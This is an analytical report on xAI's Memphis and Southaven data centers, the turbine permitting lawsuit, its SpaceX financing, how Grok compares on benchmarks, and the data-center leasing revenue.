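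Colossus 2 took longer to reach a gigawatt than Musk said. In January 2026 he announced that it was already a gigawatt cluster, but satellite images showed cooling for only 350 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. If cooling and other overheads add 40% to IT power, as Epoch AI assumes by default for a company like xAI, the whole site passed a gigawatt between April and June 2026, several months after Musk's announcement and 13 to 16 months after work began. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected 12 months for Colossus 2 and between one and 3.6 years across all the sites it covered, so xAI was still near the fast end of the range.

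Having the largest single site does not give xAI the most compute. Google has no site in Epoch AI's top five, but it spreads its own chips over many campuses, and the investor Tunguz put Google's 2025 capital spending on AI and cloud computing at about six times xAI's. OpenAI is also dividing its planned $500 billion Stargate project among seven American sites, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. One very large site is most useful for a very large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. It matters less for serving users or running many small experiments, which a lab can do in several places.

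### Turbines first, permits later

The Electrolux factory's grid connection could deliver 8 megawatts, but the first 100,000 chips needed about 150, so xAI brought in gas-burning generators on trailers. The first 14 could supply only about 35 megawatts together, so the company added turbines of around 16 megawatts each. By April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, and volunteers with a thermal camera found at least 33 giving off heat.

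The US Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. The permit limits emissions and requires the best available controls, and getting one can take a year or more. xAI avoided the wait by treating its turbines as temporary equipment. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air quality in Memphis, said it had no authority over gas generators unless they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. It granted xAI an air permit in July 2025, ten months after the full cluster started. The permit covered 15 turbines, according to Cleanview.

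By May 2025 the site was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid. Without the generators, most of the first 100,000 chips might have sat idle for up to eight months while other labs trained new models. Cleanview estimates from satellite images that the grid supply has since grown to about 300 megawatts. xAI has removed all but 12 of the turbines.

Much of the harm from this head start fell on people nearby. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, calculated from the manufacturer's data that the Memphis turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the city's largest industrial source of them. The area's air had failed to meet federal standards for three years in a row before 2024, according to the computing researcher Lockwood.

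xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the data center. The Decoder attributes the move to opposition in Memphis, and Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have expected faster approval in Mississippi. xAI also shared the cost through a joint venture that was to own about 900 megawatts of turbines, with 50.1% held by the energy company Solaris and 49.9% by xAI, according to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*. xAI began running 18 turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). In July 2026 Reuters counted 59 turbines operating near mostly Black communities with high rates of lung disease. None had a federal air permit, although their potential emissions were far above the level that requires one.

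xAI's answer is that trailer-mounted turbines are mobile, like vehicles, and so don't need the permits that a power plant does. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted this. In Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the law firm also gives the other side's reply, which is that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weakened xAI's position in January 2026, when it announced that large turbines need permits even for temporary use.

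### The NAACP's lawsuit

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech over 27 of the Southaven turbines. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, each year. These figures are calculations of potential emissions and don't measure what people breathed. The turbines stand half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The NAACP wants the court to stop xAI from running turbines without permits, require better pollution controls and impose a fine for each day of violation. It asked for emergency action after xAI added six more turbines, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action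 to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

On June 15 the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official told the court a government version of Grok "provides critical support" to the military and had played a part in recent attacks on Iran. The head of the EPA backed the motion in July, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports. Even if the military depends on Grok, it may not need every turbine in Southaven, because Anthropic and Cursor also use Colossus 2 and xAI could presumably give up some capacity without reducing the military's share.

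In October, Judge Debra Brown of the federal court in northern Mississippi let the government join the suit but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government filed its own claim on October 23, arguing that under the Constitution a private suit to enforce federal law cannot go ahead over the government's objection.

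A week later Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She rejected its arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue, that citizen suits of this kind are unconstitutional, and that the turbines are exempt because they are mobile, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Her finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules hurts xAI most, because its case for running them without permits depends on that exemption. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and Earthjustice lists no ruling on the request to stop the turbines. Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over the plant's noise, which they say has lowered their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

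A fine alone would probably not make xAI regret the trade. Federal law allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX, xAI's parent, each month to rent data center capacity. Courts usually impose much less. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more expensive, since it could idle tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. SpaceX told investors that injunctions or revoked permits could hurt its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

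### Who paid

xAI raised most of its money in a few very large rounds.

| Date | Deal | New money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sale of shares | $135 million |
| May 2024 | Sale of shares | $6 billion |
| December 2024 | Sale of shares, with BlackRock, Fidelity and Sequoia among the buyers | $6 billion |
| March 2025 | Merger with X, paid in shares (xAI valued at $80 billion, X at $33 billion after debt) | none |
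| Mid-2025 | Half debt, half shares | $10 billion |
| January 2026 | Sale of shares | $20 billion |
| February 2026 | Purchase by SpaceX, paid in shares (xAI valued at $250 billion) | none |

The March 2025 merger with X gave xAI X's users, a supply of fresh posts for training, and some advertising revenue. But it brought in no cash, and X came with $12 billion of debt from Musk's purchase of Twitter, so the combined company had to pay interest on that debt as well as pay for chips.

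By mid-2025 xAI was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in, and the rate kept rising. SpaceX's filings show that the AI business, including X, had $3.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. Its capital spending that year was $12.7 billion, by Tunguz's account. Together, the loss and capital spending came to $19.1 billion, or about $1.6 billion a month, but the business used less cash than that because the loss includes non-cash costs, such as the falling value of chips already paid for. In the first quarter of 2026, capital spending on AI alone reached $7.72 billion, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. That is nearly $2.6 billion a month, enough to use up the $20 billion round of January 2026 in under eight months.

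xAI therefore needed a richer owner or another huge round almost at once. SpaceX bought it on February 2, 2026. SpaceX had income from launches and from its satellite internet service, Starlink, and lenders could look to that income for repayment. It could also sell shares with less dilution, meaning a smaller loss of ownership for existing shareholders. To raise another $20 billion at a valuation of $250 billion, xAI would have had to give new investors 7.4% of the company (20/270). The merged company, valued at $1.25 trillion, could raise the same sum for 1.6% (20/1,270). It sold shares to the public in June.

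SpaceX's existing shareholders took on the risk in exchange. AI accounted for 76% of the merged company's capital spending in that first quarter, about three times as much as everything else combined, including rockets and satellites. The $250 billion valuation is weak evidence of what xAI was worth, because Musk controlled both companies and an outside buyer paying cash might have agreed to a very different price. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its application to sell shares to the public, records the purchase as a deal between companies "under common control".

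### Data centers in orbit

Musk's main public reason for the merger was a plan to put AI computing in space. SpaceX has asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for this. According to Tunguz's summary of the filing, SpaceX argues that AI on Earth is running short of power, and that solar panels in space generate five times as much as panels of the same area on the ground. A satellite in the right orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. Computing in orbit would also avoid local complaints about turbines and waits for a grid connection, and SpaceX owns the rockets. SpaceX's sources for market data include an article by Philip Johnston, who has an interest in the idea because he runs Starcloud, a start-up that wants to build orbital data centers.

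Skeptics' objections start with heat. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it from large panels. A flat panel that radiates from both sides loses, per square meter,

P = 2εσT⁴,

where ε is a measure of how well the surface radiates (about 0.9 for a good one), σ is a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and T is the panel's temperature in kelvins. At 60 °C, or 333 K, P is about 1,250 watts. Getting rid of the heat from 1,246 megawatts of chips, as at Colossus 2, would take about a square kilometer of panels, before allowing for any heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Solar panels that convert 25% of sunlight into electricity would need to cover another 3.7 square kilometers. Nobody has built anything close to that size in space. Dividing it among thousands of satellites makes each one manageable, but the chips then have to exchange data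 over links between satellites, which suits answering users' questions much better than training a large model.

Cost may be the bigger obstacle, because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, running 946 megawatts all year would use about $500 million of electricity, or $2.5 billion over five years. Epoch AI estimates that building Colossus 2 to that size cost $35.8 billion, much of it for chips that an orbital version would also need. If the chips, solar panels and radiators together weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic, the system would weigh about 9,500 tons, and launching it for $2.5 billion would require a price of about $260 a kilogram. SpaceX's list price for its Falcon 9 rocket works out to around $3,000 a kilogram. Its own costs are lower, and it is counting on its much larger Starship rocket to reduce them further.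 But it would also have to replace failed chips where no technician can reach them, or accept losing them.

The argument for putting data centers in orbit is therefore stronger on speed than on price. If opposition and slow grid connections stopped new data centers on Earth, companies might pay considerably more to get power sooner, as xAI did with its turbines. But orbital computing could not help xAI catch up in 2026, and all the capacity Epoch AI projects for Colossus 2 is in Memphis.

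## How close has Grok come to the best models?

Grok has led an independent ranking of AI models three times, for about five weeks, about four weeks, and a single day. By June 2026 it had dropped to twelfth, but in August it climbed back to within two points of the leader.

These positions come from two rankings. On the website LMArena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines the results of its own tests into an index. The current version has nine tests and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces the tests, so scores can only be compared within the same version.

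### From Grok-1 to Grok 4.1

xAI released Grok-1 in November 2023, after two months of training by its own account. On xAI's tests it beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and lost to GPT-4, so it was about a year behind. Grok-2 followed in August 2024 and took second place on LMArena, ahead of the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May. Its lag was about three months, at least in producing answers that people liked.

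Grok 3, which included a reasoning mode, came out on February 17, 2025. Musk said xAI had trained it with ten times the compute of Grok-2, using the new Memphis cluster. It debuted in first place on LMArena and stayed at or near the top until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it on March 25.

For Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, xAI put much more of its compute into reinforcement learning. Training took more than ten times as much processing power as it had for the previous version, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. xAI also trained the model to use tools such as web search, which it had not done with Grok 3.

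xAI presented Grok 4 as the "smartest AI in the world" (Axios, *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, 2025). Independent tests partly supported this claim. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Artificial Analysis ranked it first. METR estimated its time horizon at about 1 hour 50 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, though the margins of error overlapped. But OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, scored three points higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index, and METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

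xAI tuned Grok 4.1, released on November 17, 2025, mainly for conversation and creative writing. TheDayAfterAI News' *Grok 4.1 Launch* gives its LMArena rating as 1483, which was the highest at the time. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day with a rating of 1501. In this kind of rating system, a model that is d points ahead should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An 18-point lead on LMArena means the higher-ranked model is expected to win about 53% of head-to-head votes. Voters could barely tell the two models apart, so losing first place is weak evidence of a change in quality.

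### The Grok 3 chart

When xAI launched Grok 3, it published a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high school students. The chart showed Grok's reasoning mode ahead of o3-mini-high, the strongest version of OpenAI's o3-mini. An OpenAI employee objected that the comparison was unequal. xAI had run Grok 64 times on each question and counted the most common answer, a method called consensus@64, but showed o3-mini-high's score for a single answer. On single answers, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini-high. Babuschkin, who led xAI's engineering, replied that OpenAI had published misleading charts of its own.

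A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a test has 15 questions.

- On 10 questions, the model is right in 95% of its attempts.
- On three, it is right in 40% of its attempts, and its wrong answers are all different.
- On two, it is right in 10% of its attempts and usually gives the same wrong answer.

With one attempt per question, the model would average 9.5 + 1.2 + 0.2 = 10.9 correct answers, or 73%. With 64 attempts per question and a vote, the same model gets all of the first 10 questions right. It also gets the next three right, because about 26 of the attempts at each agree on the right answer and no wrong answer comes close. It gets the last two wrong, for a score of 13 out of 15, or 87%.

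Voting is a reasonable way to use a model, but it needs 64 times as many answers. It also only works when answers can match exactly, so it doesn't help with essays or most programming tasks. A chart that uses voting should therefore use it for every model or also show the single-answer scores.

Some of Musk's other comparisons have a similar problem. Hours after OpenAI launched GPT-5, he wrote that Grok 4 Heavy "was smarter 2 weeks ago than GPT5 is now", according to Fox Business' *Musk jabs at OpenAI, says Grok 4 Heavy 'smarter 2 weeks ago'*. Grok 4 Heavy runs several copies of the model on a problem, and it came with a $300-a-month subscription, ten times the price of the regular version. Even if he was right, he was comparing xAI's most expensive system with a product OpenAI was offering to all its users.

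Test questions can also leak into training data. Cursor, the coding company that helped train Grok 4.5, disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an old copy of its code had accidentally gone into the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's coding test, so Cursor left that result out of its announcement. Six weeks later Musk promoted the next model, Grok 4.6, for taking first place on an updated CursorBench. It scored 70.8% to Claude Fable 5's 70.5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Cursor had promised to remove the leaked code for future models, but a 0.3-point lead on a test made by xAI's partner would prove little even without the leak. The difference in cost is more meaningful, at $2.81 a task for Grok 4.6 and $17.32 for Fable 5.

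### The fall and recovery in 2026

xAI released only incremental updates over the following winter and spring. Grok 4.20 came out in February 2026, and Grok 4.3 at the end of April. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 53, four points more than the latest version of Grok 4.20. By June 7 it was twelfth, and Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4, according to MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which republishes the ranking. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI had released in February, was just above Grok 4.3, so xAI was about three months behind.

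The June ranking probably made the gap look too small. When Artificial Analysis moved to a harder version of its index, Opus 4.8 dropped to 56 and Grok 4.3 to 38. The gap between them grew from 8 points to 18, although neither model had changed.

Grok 4.5, released on July 8, was a much bigger step. It has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reported in June that xAI had finished training the new base model, the pretrained model that later stages refine. But size alone is a poor guide to quality. Musk has implied that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters, so Grok 4.5 may be half the size of a model it easily beats.

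The other main ingredient was data from Cursor, whose software programmers use to write and edit code with AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). Cursor says the training data included trillions of tokens (word fragments) from its records of how people and agents work with code. Public code mostly shows finished programs, while Cursor's records also show how developers work and how agents use software tools along the way, which a model needs to learn to do long tasks by itself.

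xAI and Cursor then used reinforcement learning on difficult problems in software and office work. They needed problems hard enough that even the best existing models failed at them. The reason is that reinforcement learning works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. If a model passes a task with probability p, the variance of its pass-or-fail results is

p(1 − p).

This is largest when the model passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. A lab therefore has to keep making harder tasks as its models improve. Cursor's engineers described each problem and how to check the solution, and large groups of AI agents built and tested the practice environments. Cursor estimates that some would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

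Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster" and that xAI said it beat Opus 4.8 on several tests. This was close to the truth. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) gave it 54 points, two below Opus 4.8 and 16 above Grok 4.3, and found that it cost much less per task than its main rivals. But Anthropic had released a better model, Claude Fable 5, in June, and it scored 60.

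Grok 4.5 is also more likely than Grok 4.3 to give false answers. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it got 52% of the questions right, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 54% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 25%. That is about 26 wrong answers in every 100 questions, compared with 16 for Grok 4.3. Users would probably still prefer Grok 4.5 if they can check its answers, but otherwise they might be better off with the older model.

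Within nine days, three more models had passed Grok. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports scores of 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 57 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

xAI answered on August 12 with Grok 4.6, which was its closest approach to the lead in 2026. It trained the model for longer, partly on an AI-generated dataset meant to improve reasoning. It also used Grok 4.5 to improve the stage in which a model learns from sample questions and answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

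Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 (62) and Claude Opus 5 (63). Grok did best at long office tasks. On a private test that simulates projects lasting several weeks, it performed about as well as Fable 5 but worse than the Opus 5 models. That result is better evidence of real ability than a high score on a public test. Grok 4.6 also tied with Opus 5 for first place on the index's agent section (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). According to Forkast, it was weaker on pure coding tasks, which is surprising given how much coding data went into it.

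John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios that he "wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic" (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). The article also reports that the leading labs had stronger unreleased models, some of which they considered too sensitive for public use. Public rankings leave those models out, so they understate how far xAI is behind the best existing models.

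Grok 4.6 stayed close to the lead for less than a month. On September 9, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the new OpenAI model scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which Grok 4.6 had tied.

Grok 4.7 came out on September 21. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that it had a new base model and that xAI gave it harder reinforcement learning tasks and more time to work on them. In the company's own tests, it clearly beat Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design but lost to GPT-6 Astra on chip design. Musk made a more modest claim a week before the launch, saying that Grok 4.7 was about as good as Opus 5.0 but not Opus 5.1, and that its handling of images and other media still needed fixing, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).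 His comparison deserves more weight than the two benchmarks the company chose, because he had a strong incentive to rate the model highly.

The table estimates each model's capability lag at release.

| Model | Release | Standing at the time | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on xAI's tests | About 12 months |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Second on LMArena | About 3 months |
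| Grok 3 | February 2025 | First on LMArena | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | First on the Artificial Analysis index | None |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | First on LMArena for a day | None |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Twelfth on the Artificial Analysis index by June | About 3 months |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Fourth on the Artificial Analysis index | At least 1 month |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Two points behind the leader | About 2 months |
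| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | Level with Opus 5.0, according to Musk | 6 to 9 weeks |

These estimates are rough, and each zero applies only to the ranking it came from. People preferred Grok 3's answers to those of other models, for example, but o3-mini-high was better at competition mathematics. The lag is also smallest on the day a lab releases a model, and grows until its next release. In early December, xAI's newest public model was still Grok 4.7, and Anthropic had reached the level of Opus 5.0 about four months earlier.

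Grok was probably fourth at best in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the first two places on the Artificial Analysis index. On November 10, Musk wrote on X that even the unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a "masterpiece" (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). If Grok 4.8 improves on Grok 4.7, at least three models from two other labs were ahead of anything xAI had released. Grok would rank even lower if Google's Gemini 4 or the best Chinese models had also passed it.

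### Musk's forecasts

Musk's predictions about future models have been much less reliable than his claims about existing ones. In November 2025 he told an investment conference that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and understand live video, and gave it about a 10% chance of achieving AGI. He had also said it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure. xAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not appeared by December 7, 2026, more than eight months late, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

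The plan for Grok 5 has also grown. In April 2026 Musk said that xAI was training seven models at once on Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he didn't say which would become Grok 5. In August he said that xAI would train Grok 5 on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years. These changes may explain part of the delay, but they make it hard to tell whether xAI is late with the model it promised or has replaced it with another.

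Musk's short-range forecasts have missed by less. xAI aimed to release its 1.5-trillion-parameter model in mid-June, and it came out as Grok 4.5 about three weeks later. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", Axios reported. It took almost six weeks, and by his own account it was only about as good as Opus 5.0, which was already on sale when he made the prediction.

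Musk also misjudged a rival. In September 2025 he wrote that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". The following July he said he had been "clearly wrong" and that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). To his credit, he corrected himself in public and has since been fairly frank about where Grok stands, but he has kept making ambitious forecasts. In September 2026 he said that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, and when someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that it would be Grok 5. In November he expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 in perhaps two or three months. Given his record, it will probably take longer, and Anthropic will probably have a better model by then.

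### Why more compute did not keep Grok in front

Compute clearly helped xAI catch up. In 15 months, xAI went from Grok-1, which was a year behind the best models, to first place on LMArena with a model trained on ten times the compute of its predecessor. A new lab probably could not have done that with a few thousand chips.

But more compute gives a lab a lead only if the lab uses it about as well as its rivals do. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training compute, by Epoch AI's speculative estimates. xAI may also have lost time because of its software. Musk said its engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the programs that train and run its models, according to 新智元. Such work can matter as much as buying chips. For example, if better software raises the share of time that chips do useful work from 30% to 40%, a lab gets a third more training from the same data center.

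Another limit is the shortage of good training tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model learns very little from tasks it always passes or always fails, however much compute a lab uses. Grok 4.5's 16-point improvement came after xAI gained access to Cursor's data and its system for building difficult tasks. The new model was also three times larger, and xAI had newer chips, so it's impossible to say how much of the improvement came from Cursor, but the timing suggests that compute hadn't been xAI's only constraint.

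xAI's advantage in compute was also smaller than the size of its buildings suggests. Google has more compute in total, and xAI rents some of its own to competitors. Axios reported that xAI trained Grok 4.5 on the same pool of computing capacity that it leases to Anthropic and Google. 新智元, citing SpaceX's filings, puts the Anthropic agreement at about 325,000 chips. That is nearly half the roughly 670,000 that xAI had installed at its two Memphis sites by June 2026. Anthropic can use those chips to train or run the models that Grok is trying to beat.

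A defender of Musk's strategy could argue that it has not yet had a full test. Colossus 2 did not reach about 950 megawatts until June 2026, and xAI released three flagship models in the next three and a half months, each better than the last by xAI's account. Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, is the first model xAI has trained with its rewritten software, and Grok 5 should be far larger. If Grok 5 takes a clear lead and holds it for several months, that would be good evidence that xAI's earlier problem was using its chips effectively for training. If it leads for only a few weeks, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 did, the case for spending so much on compute will look much weaker.

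## Has the bet paid off as a business?

In the third quarter of 2026, xAI's business went from a loss to a small operating profit, mostly because it had begun renting its data centers to other AI companies. SpaceX does not publish separate accounts for xAI. It reports results for a segment, formerly called AI and now called Super Intelligence, that combines Grok, X, the data centers and, since August, Cursor.

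| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.82 billion | −$2.47 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.56 billion | −$1.26 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $7.56 billion | +$0.43 billion | $16.4 billion |

Revenue in that third quarter was more than double the total for 2025. But accountants spread the cost of chips and buildings over several years, so the operating result includes only a small part of the recent capital spending. The segment has spent about $53 billion on these assets since the start of 2025. Four quarters like the latest one would produce $1.7 billion in operating profit, a return of about 3% on that spending. SpaceX pays an average of almost 5.9% on the $25 billion of bonds it issued after its listing, according to the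 transcript of its August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026). The return should improve, because many of the chips were new or not yet running, and Google's full lease payments started only in October.

### Where the revenue comes from

Until the spring of 2026, the segment earned more from advertising on X than from anything else. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* calculates that without this advertising, the segment would have supplied 6.7% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. That is about $1.25 billion, so advertising brought in nearly $2 billion. Chowdhry's *SpaceX* reports that subscriptions to Grok and X together earned about $365 million that year. According to the newsletter theinnovationattorney, the prospectus does not give separate figures for Grok subscriptions or for sales to developers who build Grok into their own software.

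Revenue tripled to $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and $1.6 billion of that came from new leases. Other revenue was about $960 million, only 17% more than in the first quarter.

EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $538 million from advertising and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure", which combines the leases, Cursor and all sales of Grok. At its full contract rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue. That leaves roughly $3.3 billion of the solutions and infrastructure revenue from other tenants, Cursor, subscriptions and developers.

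Without Anthropic's payments, the segment would have lost around $3 billion in the quarter instead of making $431 million. It would have saved some electricity but still borne most of the cost of the chips.

### The leases

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data center. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown then announced on X that the company was expanding into Colossus 2, according to The Decoder. The contract runs until May 2029 and would bring SpaceX about $45 billion if it runs to term. But The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time.

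Google signed a lease shortly before SpaceX's listing. Asianet Newsable reports that it pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 NVIDIA chips from October 2026 to June 2029, a total of just over $30 billion. ICTbusiness also lists Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models, as a customer. In July SpaceX signed further contracts worth $6.7 billion over six months, starting in October.

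Google is paying about $8,400 a month for each chip, more than twice Anthropic's rate of about $3,800 (if Anthropic has the 325,000 chips reported from SpaceX's filings). Part of the difference must come from the older chips in Colossus 1. The rest may reflect a tighter market, since SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told analysts the terms were improving with each agreement.

Johnsen also said that new spending on computing was paying for itself in less than a year. This is believable for Google's lease, given Epoch AI's estimate that adding 110,000 GB300 chips at Colossus 2 costs about $9.5 billion. If the chips Google is leasing cost the same, its payments would cover their cost in a little over ten months, before electricity, staff and taxes. Over the full 33 months, Google would pay about three times what the equipment cost.

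Customers accept such prices because they need chips sooner than they can build data centers. Musk expects the shortage to last. He told analysts that production of computer memory, which he considers the main bottleneck, was growing by about 20% a year while demand was growing by 200% or more. But a customer that pays for a data center three times over has a strong incentive to build its own and leave, and if enough AI companies do that, prices will fall.

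SpaceX's own accounts suggest that much of the lease income is not guaranteed. The Anthropic and Google leases are worth about $75 billion if they run to full term, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX counted only $14.1 billion in contracted sales from all the cloud agreements it signed that quarter. The smaller figure most likely leaves out payments that customers could still cancel.

SpaceX also began with very few tenants. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, a single "Customer B", probably Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter. That is about $1.5 billion, nearly all of the quarter's new lease revenue. Google and the contracts signed in July make SpaceX less dependent on Anthropic, but its known tenants are all AI companies and would probably cut back at the same time in a slump.

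### How many people use Grok?

In its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly Grok users in March 2026, counting anyone with an account who had used the service at least once in 30 days. Asking Grok to explain one post would be enough. Many of these users were probably not choosing Grok over another chatbot, because X puts it in front of people who came to read posts. About 1.9 million people, or 1.6% of those users, paid for Grok, according to Chowdhry. The whole segment, including X, had 6.3 million paying subscribers.

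ChatGPT's audience is far larger. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used it every week, a stricter measure than monthly use. In early January 2026, the web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to AI chatbot websites, Gemini 21%, Grok 3% and Claude 2%. These shares are almost a year old, and they understate Grok's reach because they leave out phone apps and the use of Grok inside X. They still put Grok far behind ChatGPT and Gemini.

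Grok had more website visits than Claude, but xAI had built more computing capacity than its own customers needed, while Anthropic had too little to serve all its paying customers. Much of Claude's revenue comes from programmers and businesses, who often reach it through other software and give it long tasks that use a lot of computing power. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic wanted the Memphis chips mainly to serve Claude's subscribers.

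Demand for Grok has since improved. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that use of Grok, measured in tokens, tripled soon after Grok 4.5 came out in July. She gave no starting level, so it is hard to tell how much revenue the increase brought in.

### Did the buildings rescue a failed bet?

These results may mean that Grok fell short and the data centers saved the investment. The timing supports this, since SpaceX signed its first big tenant in May 2026, when Grok was well behind the leaders and the segment was losing more than $800 million a month. In the prospectus, SpaceX called the Anthropic deal a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", which a lab that was winning customers quickly would have needed itself.

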